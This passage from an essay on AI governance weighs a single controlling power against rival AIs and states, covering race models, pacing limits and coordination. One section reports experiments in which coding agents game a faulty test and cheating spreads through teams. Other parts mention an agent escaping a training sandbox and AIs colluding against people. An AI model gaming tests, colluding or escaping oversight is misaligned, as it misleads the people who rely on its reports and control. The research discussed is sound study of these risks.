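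Yudkowsky has conceded that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but he doubts that they could stop the stronger ones that would soon follow. Drexler would use the weaker AIs to prepare defences. Some would search for ways to attack and others for ways to block those attacks, in simulation, so that people could build the defences before anyone had a stronger AI. If that worked, the AIs would only have to remain honest checks for a limited time. The plan would fail if the defences took years to build and the stronger AIs arrived in months.

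The objection also assumes that none of the AIs cares about people. If two of the twenty did, they could understand the others' proposals, speak for humanity in the negotiations, and warn people about a plot. They might still get poor terms because they would be outnumbered eighteen to two. But a weak representative is much better than none, so the collusion objection is most serious when the AIs' failures are correlated and all twenty are misaligned.

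Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies economists' ideas about rulers to a misaligned superintelligence, and concludes from a simple model that, under surprisingly weak conditions, it would not take everything from people. One idea is that a ruler who taxes too heavily loses people and businesses to neighbouring jurisdictions. This would favour having several AIs, at least if they did not agree on a common tax. Another is that a ruler with a stake in the whole economy gains by leaving its subjects productive, which could restrain a single AI as well. But both restraints weaken if people no longer produce much that an AI wants.

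### Cheating that spreads through a team

Researchers can't yet test whether superintelligences would conspire, but they can test whether ordinary AI agents keep their good behaviour when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the supplied tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were told not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report a task that they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce that wrong answer.

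Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each marked as accepted or rejected by the automatic tests. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that defined an accepted program as one that passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

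Rejecting cheats did not prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the programs and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the file also cheated. They may have taken a method from the file as well as permission, since it showed them how to pass a test that every honest program failed.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no program carried a label. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The habit did not carry over to the second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, agents were given a new problem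 in the same conversation. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty file.

Contact between AIs can therefore correlate failures that were independent at first. If ten agents each have a 7% chance of cheating, there is about a 52% chance that at least one will. Without contact, the chance that all ten cheat is negligible. But if the tests accept the first cheat and the other agents see it, nearly all of them may cheat too. This estimate only roughly combines figures from different experiments, but it shows how a shared record could spread one agent's failure to the whole team.

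Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning in the team's chat, and 2 did after two. But when the file already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid suggests that systems accept a program only after it passes hidden tests, and give honest agents a chance to warn the team before then.

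Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A team with models from several developers might thus include at least one that resists cheating, as supporters of several AIs hope. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and notes other researchers' finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A government therefore could not safely decide in advance which model would be honest.

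Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in other kinds of work.

### A danger outside everyone's task

A team can also do harm without any member breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same jobs, using five Claude models. In the two software jobs, each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model and working towards the same goals.

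One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to decide whether to miss the safety target or the cost target.

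Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tested only single agents, or only one kind of team job, could not have predicted these results.

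Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers worked on their own parts and tested the complete program less often, so they found less of the harm. When they did find it, they were less likely to fix it. Single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams across the models, but only about 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation fitted the news job less well.

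Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On ten consulting jobs, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Opus 4.1, the model that had shown a clear gap there.

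The failure of peer review suggests that a second AI does not automatically make a system safer. It is not a fair test of Drexler's proposal, though, because the reviewers were copies of the same model on the same team, whereas his critics would differ from the AIs they criticise and have opposing objectives. The remedy that worked also brings back some of the original worry, since a team that depends on one safety lead is vulnerable if that lead is at fault.

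### From teammates to rival powers

The agents in both studies were on the same side. Rival states' AIs would have different operators and often different developers, and they would hide much of their work. An AI that caught a rival state's AI breaking an arms treaty would help its own state by exposing the breach, whereas Vaid's agents had nothing to gain by reporting a teammate. Cheating might therefore spread less easily between rivals than within a team.

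Shared dangers could still go unattended, but for another reason. The programmers overlooked harm that lay outside their tasks. Their project manager could fix that by naming a safety lead, just as the designers in *Worse Together* could give separate agents common instructions. A state, however, may know that it should act against a common danger and hope that another state will act instead. Independent powers have no manager, so they would have to agree on a lead and let it inspect and overrule them all, which would take them a good part of the way to a singleton.

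Neither study tests Yudkowsky's prediction. Vaid's agents copied one another without agreeing to, and Srinivasan's neglected a danger without aiming to harm anyone. But the results show that a model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. This applies more directly to a singleton than to its alternatives, because a world government that ran its offices with a million copies of one model, all reading the same records, would resemble the teams in these studies much more than a set of hostile states would.

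## How competition raises the cost of control, and what removing rivals would change

Developing AI carefully means giving up some speed, money or capability, and a company or state with competitors may decide that it can't do this unless its rivals do too. A singleton would have no rivals to hurry it, so it could take as long as it liked. This is the strongest reason to think that a singleton would make AI control easier, although a singleton that relied on one AI might have nobody to correct it.

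Part of this safety cost is one-time and part is ongoing. A developer that tests a new AI for four months before selling it loses four months of sales, but a rule that the AI must ask permission before risky steps adds costs for as long as it is in force.

Leading developers report that safety measures have already weakened their competitive position. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a pause the company said came "at a real competitive cost". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article by Tech Trenches,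 points out that outsiders cannot check such dates. But Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

### Falling behind with every new design

In 2013, Wei Dai told Christiano on LessWrong that only a singleton could deal with this cost. Dai was assuming that no AI would suddenly improve itself beyond all rivals, and the argument went roughly as follows:

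1. AI capability arrives in bursts, and each burst brings a new kind of design.
2. Control methods depend on the design, so researchers can do little of the work in advance.
3. After each burst, careful people wait until they can control the new AI, while others deploy it at once.
4. AIs are easy to copy, so the uncontrolled ones quickly take over work that people and controlled AIs used to do, and most of the new wealth goes to them.
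5. Careful people therefore end each burst with a smaller share of the world, and only a singleton can make everyone else wait.

Dai called the result value drift, meaning a change in the values of humanity as a whole. This can happen without any individual's values changing, because the people who move first spread their values faster.

Some of these people are careless because they care more about fame next year than about the far future, but others have aims that are easy to put into a machine. One of Dai's examples was someone who wants to fill the universe with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Such a person might control an AI perfectly well and still outcompete a household that wants security, decency and some money for the children, because how much safety slows an operator down depends partly on what the operator wants.

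An example with invented numbers shows how the losses add up. Suppose careful people and early deployers each start with half the world's wealth. With every new design, the early deployers quadruple their wealth, while the careful people, who start later, triple theirs. After ten designs, the careful people are about 59,000 times as rich as they were, but their share has fallen from 50% to about 5%. Secure property rights do not prevent this, because nobody has taken anything from the careful people. Dai's concern was their share of the future universe, most of which nobody owns yet.

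How much care slows growth matters a great deal. If care reduced growth by only 1% per design, the careful would still have a 47% share after ten designs. Their share would fall to 27% after a hundred, so even a small reduction is serious if it never ends.

Dai did not expect a singleton to prevent the drift, because humanity as a whole did not seem strategic enough to form one before much of the drift had happened, or before people had settled too far into space for a single agency to govern them.

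### Christiano's reply

Christiano at first considered value drift and singletons "mostly orthogonal". He thought the difficulty was passing on values that are hard to write down, which any operator would face, with or without rivals. After Dai explained the argument about delay, Christiano conceded that a singleton could help, but not that one was necessary. He noted that the same reasoning would apply to biology, physics or even early explosives.

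The comparison with explosives is not quite fair to Dai, because an early lead in AI, unlike one in gunpowder, might keep growing as its earnings are reinvested. But Dai's fourth step also has a weakness, in that wealth that goes to uncontrolled AIs does not go to the people who deployed them. Those people have given up control of their own property, and many would want to wait too if they understood this. The argument works better for people with simple aims or short horizons, who do get what they want by moving first.

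The two also disagreed about how to spend effort. Christiano tentatively favoured anything that brought serious work on AI safety forward twice as much as it brought AI forward, and thought ten times as much would be a clear win. He had earlier accepted 1.1 times, but a short discussion changed his mind. Dai found it hard to see how anyone could speed up control research enough to keep up with people who skipped it.

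Dai's argument shows that careful people need either the power to make others wait or methods that require so little extra work that they don't have to wait themselves. A singleton would provide that power, but laws and treaties might provide enough of it too.

### A race between two teams, or five

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the incentive to skimp on safety into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model uses five quantities:

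- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety.
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

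The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the teams are in identical positions. We can therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a safety level *s* that all of them would choose and none would want to change alone. Each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*.

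If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s*, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. Against this, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

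as long as µ is less than *en*. If µ is equal to *en* or greater, every team chooses total safety.

When µ and *e* both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, and five teams have a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

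| What the teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Their own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a close rival has to take risks to stay ahead. Extra teams usually, but not always, increase the danger. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

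The model has a single race with a single winner, so it fits Dai's slow decline poorly and is closer to a race to *become* a singleton. If the teams believe that whoever finishes first will rule everyone, losing looks worse, which raises enmity and makes them skimp more on safety. The prospect of a singleton could therefore make AI more dangerous in the years before one exists.

### With one team left

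The formula balances precautions against the chance of beating a rival, so it doesn't apply if only one team remains. That team wins whatever it does. Lowering its safety would only increase the chance of disaster, so it chooses total safety.

The chance of disaster in the model is then zero, but only because *s* is defined as the probability that the AI works, so a team that takes every precaution succeeds by definition. The model assumes that someone knows precautions that good, and whether anyone does is the technical question of AI control.

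An additional variable, which is not in the original model, brings the question back. Let *q* be the chance that an AI works when its builders take every precaution they know of. A team's chance of success is then *qs* instead of *s*. The new factor multiplies both the gain from winning and the cost of extra risk, so it cancels out, and the teams choose the same safety levels as before. With µ and *e* at 1 and nobody's capability known, the chances of success are:

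| How good the known precautions are | Two teams | One team |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.9 | 45% | 90% |
| *q* = 0.1 | 5% | 10% |

Removing the rival doubles the chance of success whether or not researchers know how to build a safe AI, but it adds 45 percentage points if they know and only 5 if they don't. A singleton is therefore most valuable when the technical problem is mostly solved and competition stops people from using the solution. If nobody knows how to build a safe AI, a singleton mainly gives researchers more time to work on the problem.

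That time could help a lot if decades of research would raise *q*, but any AI that helped to remove the rivals would have been used before that research was done.

Smaller changes can also help. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, share technology, build trust and agree on common aims. In the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, merging five teams into two reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. Halving the enmity between the remaining two then eliminates the risk without a singleton, assuming again that full precautions work.

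### Copying whatever works

The other way to answer Dai is to make control easy enough that careful people can deploy AI as soon as anyone else. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes what this would achieve. The assumption is that people could use any strategy an uncontrolled AI could use to gain influence over the future, if they had similar resources and AIs that work for them. They would gain about as much influence as the uncontrolled AI, and could decide later how to use it.

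Suppose people's AIs manage 90% of the world's wealth and uncontrolled AIs manage the other 10%. Suppose also that the people are divided into nine groups, each with as much wealth as the uncontrolled AIs. If every group can copy the best strategy available, no group should end up worse off than the uncontrolled AIs, and people should keep about 90% of the future. This symmetry argument goes back to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

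A low safety cost makes the copying possible. If an uncontrolled AI would invest in robot factories, the family's savings AI can do the same and hand over the profits when the family asks. The family does not need to understand robots or have a world government hold back its competitors. In the earlier calculation, its wealth would grow almost fourfold instead of threefold with each new design.

Dai expected each new AI design to need new control methods, so controlling today's designs with little overhead would not be enough. Christiano therefore wanted techniques that keep working, with little overhead, as AI improves. If he was wrong to think such techniques exist, the copying fails at the first design that nobody can control with little overhead.

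### When copying fails

AI may serve a measurable aim, such as a larger account balance, better than it serves a family's real wishes. Institutions have the same problem, since a company can track its profits more easily than its contribution to society. Groups with simple aims may also agree with one another more easily.

People's AIs would also have to keep their owners alive while competing with uncontrolled AIs, which could make use of a planet without breathable air. They would have to protect their owners from persuasion too, because an AI that could talk people into changing their aims would not need to take their money.

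Christiano worried that the family might make mistakes of its own, such as handing its savings to an AI it should not trust, or spending everything now and leaving the future to others. Dai thought there was a deeper conflict, since an AI that respects its owner's mistaken wishes will lose ground to one that has no such owner. Christiano replied that the family's instruction should be closer to "get us resources and keep us in charge of them" than to "start a car company". An AI could follow this instruction with strategies the family would never have thought of. This form of control is demanding, because the AI would need to understand what staying in charge means to the family.

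Copying can fail even between equals if one of them has more to lose from a fight. The symmetry argument requires that one side's loss is always the other's gain, but a war can leave both with nothing. In one example from the later discussion, a game has two players, A and B. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and mutual destruction at 0, while B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0.

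A moves first. It can surrender, pass the turn to B, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of destroying both. If A passes, B has the same choices. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If A passes, B will press the button, because pressing is worth 60% of 3, or 1.8, to B and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. A loses despite having the same button as B and the first turn, because it still values a win by B. In the race model's terms, A has an enmity of a third and B has an enmity of 1. Lowering everyone's enmity together reduces risk, but a player who is less hostile than its opponent can end up giving way.

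An established singleton would not have to play this game, since nobody could threaten it with mutual destruction. It could also stop companies from making air unbreathable to save money. But its leaders could still misunderstand their own aims or be misled by a persuasive AI, and a good life would be no easier to measure without rivals.

### When waiting is the best reply

A singleton is most useful if everyone would race no matter what the others did. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in an essay on restraining AI development that people are too quick to assume everyone would.

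In his example, a country thinks that if it rushes to build superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out and a 50% chance of a world order led by that country. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%, and the world order that follows is somewhere between the two.

Carlsmith does not put values on these orders, but doing so makes the choice easier to see. Let the country value its own order at 1, its rival's at 0.5, the shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Suppose that if both rush, each is equally likely to be first. The country's expected results are then:

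| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Each country does best to wait if its rival waits and to rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The two countries need to trust each other to wait, but neither has an incentive to rush once it is confident that the other will not.

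If the country thinks its rival's order is as bad as extinction, a shared order halfway between its own and its rival's is worth only 0.5. Waiting together then yields 0.45, while rushing alone still yields 0.5. The country now rushes whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With these risks, the country rushes regardless of its rival's choice when it values its rival's order at less than about a ninth of its own.

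Carlsmith adds that real players may be worse than either game suggests. A leader who does not believe AI is dangerous will rush regardless and has no reason to sign an agreement. Reassurance won't change that, so someone has to be able to overrule the leader. A national government can already overrule a company on its own territory, so something like a singleton is needed only for a state that does not believe AI is dangerous.

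### Limits that developers set together

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested measuring capability partly by a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better.

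On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind, which is Dai's concern applied to companies. But they also value competition, because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A common limit would keep several companies in business while removing some of the reward for skimping on safety. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

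Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores as a first step and acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when two hostile teams learn each other's capabilities. Yet developers cannot check that everyone is keeping to a common limit without showing one another their progress, so disclosure without an agreement may be the riskiest combination.

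Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in a limit based on this one. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives some of the figures that Kaplan compared. The loss in the table is another form of the same measure, and the index is Anthropic's version of a general capability score:

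| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Although the limit is meant to protect control, it could make control harder by pushing developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a model trained on flawed rewards can learn to maximise its score instead of doing what its operator wants.

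Developers could also cheat a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that somebody could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model might stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly. They would still welcome a perplexity limit as one measure among several. Kaplan also prefers a mixture, including tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one.

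A singleton would also need a measure. If it let several laboratories operate, they could game a bad limit as easily as rival companies could, and a government that ran the only laboratory might deceive itself. But a singleton would be better able to punish cheating and replace failed rules, because it wouldn't have to get everyone to agree first.

Competition can reward care. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front to set an example this way, and that doing so encourages the others to race.

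### National law and foreign rivals

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. He also called for federal law because he thinks voluntary measures cannot achieve widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). His proposals include risk assessments before each new training run, mandatory outside testing, and a regulator that could block a dangerous release.

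Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this kind of law. An aviation authority can decide whether an aircraft is safe without building aircraft, and manufacturers do not have to merge or share designs to get its approval. An AI regulator could likewise demand evidence of safety before a company took its next dangerous step. If every company in the country had to meet the same standard, none would lose business to a domestic rival by meeting it. The regulator would do for companies much of what a singleton would do for states, and the companies could still compete in other ways.

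The law would not bind foreign companies. Amodei has argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six or seven months, and at 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs, published ideas and proven methods. If American companies released models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so they would slow down somewhat too.

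This bears on Dai's argument, in which early deployers keep their full speed while careful people wait. Early deployers would slow down if they depended on the careful people for their next design. That dependence protects a leader who waits, but it does not help a careful company that is already behind, and the protection weakens if followers learn to invent more for themselves.

A measurable lead may also fail to reassure anyone. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If fear rather than the size of the gap drives the race, widening the gap will not make a government willing to slow down.

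An international agreement could deal with foreign rivals directly, but Carlsmith sees two serious obstacles. Regulators need to see a developer's secrets to judge whether its next AI is safe. American companies might show theirs to an American agency, but the United States would expect an international body with Chinese staff to leak them. States could avoid this problem by sharing everything or banning further progress, but neither option appeals to the country in the lead.

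The other obstacle is that algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress by reducing the number of researchers and experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could for decades.

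A singleton might sustain a pause longer than a treaty could, because it could search everywhere and no foreign power could protect a secret laboratory. But Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to stop research on algorithms much more frightening than the inspection of chips and datacenters. He also worries that one country or coalition might enforce restraint through military supremacy and then abuse its position. So a singleton's advantage over a treaty is greatest for long pauses, which also require the most dangerous powers.

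A long pause would delay safe superintelligence, which might greatly reduce both the death rate and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year, and Carlsmith puts the catastrophe risk at roughly 0.1% a year. On these figures, he estimates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give future generations. He expects the first few years of a pause to easily meet that threshold.

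Waiting might not be worthwhile in later years. If research had slowed until each year reduced the risk by only 0.05 points, waiting another year would do more harm than good, even by the standard most favourable to delay. Competing powers would probably have ended the pause long before then, perhaps too early. A singleton could end it at the right time, but nobody could force it to do so if its leaders preferred to wait.

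## What solving control is worth if the world must coordinate anyway

Suppose people learn to control AI, but some later technology will destroy the world unless a singleton, or something nearly as strong, keeps anyone from getting it. Controlling AI would then remove one danger, but humanity would face the next with the same quarrelling states. Christiano's *Handling destructive technology*, posted on 14 November 2016, addresses this objection. In a roundup, *my recent posts*, he introduced it as an attempt to explain the upside of AI control if people eventually need to build a singleton anyway.

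### Delaying the inevitable

Solving AI control seems to change nothing, whether or not people get their house in order before powerful AI arrives. Christiano uses that phrase to mean coordinating so well that nobody anywhere uses a technology that could destroy the world. If people manage this in time, nobody builds a dangerous AI, so it doesn't matter whether researchers know how to control one. If they never manage it, controlled AI only keeps them alive until somebody misuses a later technology.

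This leaves out the possibility that people fail to coordinate before AI but succeed afterwards. A patient may need heart surgery this year and a new kidney within ten years. If no donor is ever found, the surgery only delays death, but it isn't pointless while there is still a chance of finding one.

Christiano valued the delay mainly because people would have powerful AI to help them during it. Such AI would speed up the invention of destructive technologies, but he argued that it could help coordination just as much. For instance, it might guard chip factories, check that a rival is keeping to a treaty, or find terms both sides can accept.

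Christiano has continued to take the later danger seriously. In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), he wrote that technology may reach a point where one person's share of humanity's resources is enough to easily destroy the world, and that society would need to change significantly to cope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise predicts that AI will bring some technologies that are fairly cheap to attack with and infeasible to defend against. If one of these were an engineered disease that any small laboratory could make, the world would have to prevent every laboratory from making it, year after year.

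### A model with two hurdles

In a later discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano put his answer into what he called a very crude quantitative model. It has two probabilities:

- *P*₁ is the chance that the world coordinates before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without control.
- *P*₂ is the chance that the world coordinates before the next hurdle after AI, such as a destructive technology.

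The value of solving control is the amount by which it raises the chance that things go well in the long run. Without control, the world gets past AI only if it has already coordinated, which has probability *P*₁. With control and no later hurdle, the world is certain to get through, so control is worth 1 − *P*₁. If there is a later hurdle, the world must still coordinate before reaching it, even with control. This has probability *P*₂, so control is worth *P*₂ − *P*₁.

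Let *q* be the chance that the world coordinates between the two hurdles if it failed to do so before AI. (It has nothing to do with the *q* in the race model.) The world can be ready for the later hurdle by coordinating early, or by failing early and succeeding in between, so

*P*₂ = *P*₁ + (1 − *P*₁)*q*.

Subtracting *P*₁ from both sides gives

*P*₂ − *P*₁ = (1 − *P*₁)*q*.

This is the value of control without a later hurdle, multiplied by *q*. Christiano thought *q* was at least one half, so a later hurdle would at most halve the value of solving control. If *P*₁ is 0.2, the results are:

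| Chance of coordinating between the hurdles | *P*₂ | Value of control, no later hurdle | Value of control, later hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Out of 100 such worlds, 20 coordinate before AI arrives and don't need the control problem to be solved already. Solving it gets the other 80 past AI. If there is a later hurdle, 40 of those 80 survive it when *q* is 0.5, but only 8 do when *q* is 0.1.

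Nobody knows whether a later hurdle of this kind will appear, and this uncertainty matters most to people who are pessimistic about coordination. If *q* is 0.1 and the chance of a later hurdle is 70%, solving control is worth about 0.30 on average. Four fifths of that value comes from the possibility that the hurdle never appears.

Pessimism about coordination also lowers *P*₁. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI governance requires coordination qualitatively beyond what successful arms control achieved. It expects the major powers to distrust one another over who would run a single global project for all transformative AI development. If that is right, *P*₁ is low, which makes control more valuable because more worlds need it. But the same mistrust would probably outlast the arrival of AI and lower *q* too. If *P*₁ is 0.05 and *q* is 0.1, control is worth 0.95 without a later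 hurdle and about 0.1 with one.

### Whether one half is too high

Dai thought one half seemed really high. Christiano had argued in his essay only that AI could help with coordination as much as with destructive technology, and Dai did not see how that led to one half.

Dai was right that it doesn't follow. Suppose that, without AI, the next destructive technology is 40 years away and adequate coordination is 60 years away. If AI speeds up both tenfold, the technology arrives in four years and the coordination in six, which is still too late. Coordination would arrive first only if AI sped it up more than it sped up the technology.

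Controlled AI might well help coordination less than it helps research. An AI can run experiments all night, but voters and legislatures need time to understand a proposal and trust the people behind it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that many of the challenges AI makes arrive sooner are not about AI, including nuclear weapons, missile defence and space governance. People would have to face them while the world is changing disorientingly fast.

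Christiano's forecasts now suggest that there may be little time between hurdles. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects AI to improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as it automates AI research. That could soon mean billions of AI agents that think much faster than the best humans and outperform them at almost everything. A few years is not long to negotiate a treaty that every state will keep. But if people controlled those agents, they would have far more help negotiating than diplomats have ever had. How much that help would achieve depends on whether coordination fails mainly because the problems are difficult, which AI could make easier, or because governments don't want to give up power, which is harder for an adviser to change.

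Failure to coordinate before AI would also be evidence that humanity is bad at coordinating. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be good or bad at it, with an 80% chance of succeeding in any one period if it is good and a 10% chance if it is bad. Its overall chance before AI is then 45%. If it fails, it is probably bad at coordinating, and its chance in the next period drops to about 23%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who expects *q* to be one half needs a reason to think that the world will coordinate better after AI than its record suggests. AI's help could be that reason, and so could a frightening accident that kills relatively few people.

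### Hurdles that only obedient AI has to stop at

Dai worried more about philosophical hurdles than about destructive technologies. These hurdles are questions an AI has to answer before it can safely take some step, such as what people really value, or how to reason or bargain well. The bakery's merger offer raises several of them. An AI that redesigns itself to keep up with newer AIs faces another, because it has to know which changes would leave its owner's values intact.

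Christiano treated such a philosophical hurdle like a destructive technology. Institutions strong enough to stop anyone from releasing a disease could also stop anyone from acting on a crude answer to a philosophical question. He and Dai both already expected destructive technologies, so adding philosophical hurdles would only change when the next hurdle came. He therefore thought their disagreement about philosophy would realistically change the value of control by much less than a factor of two.

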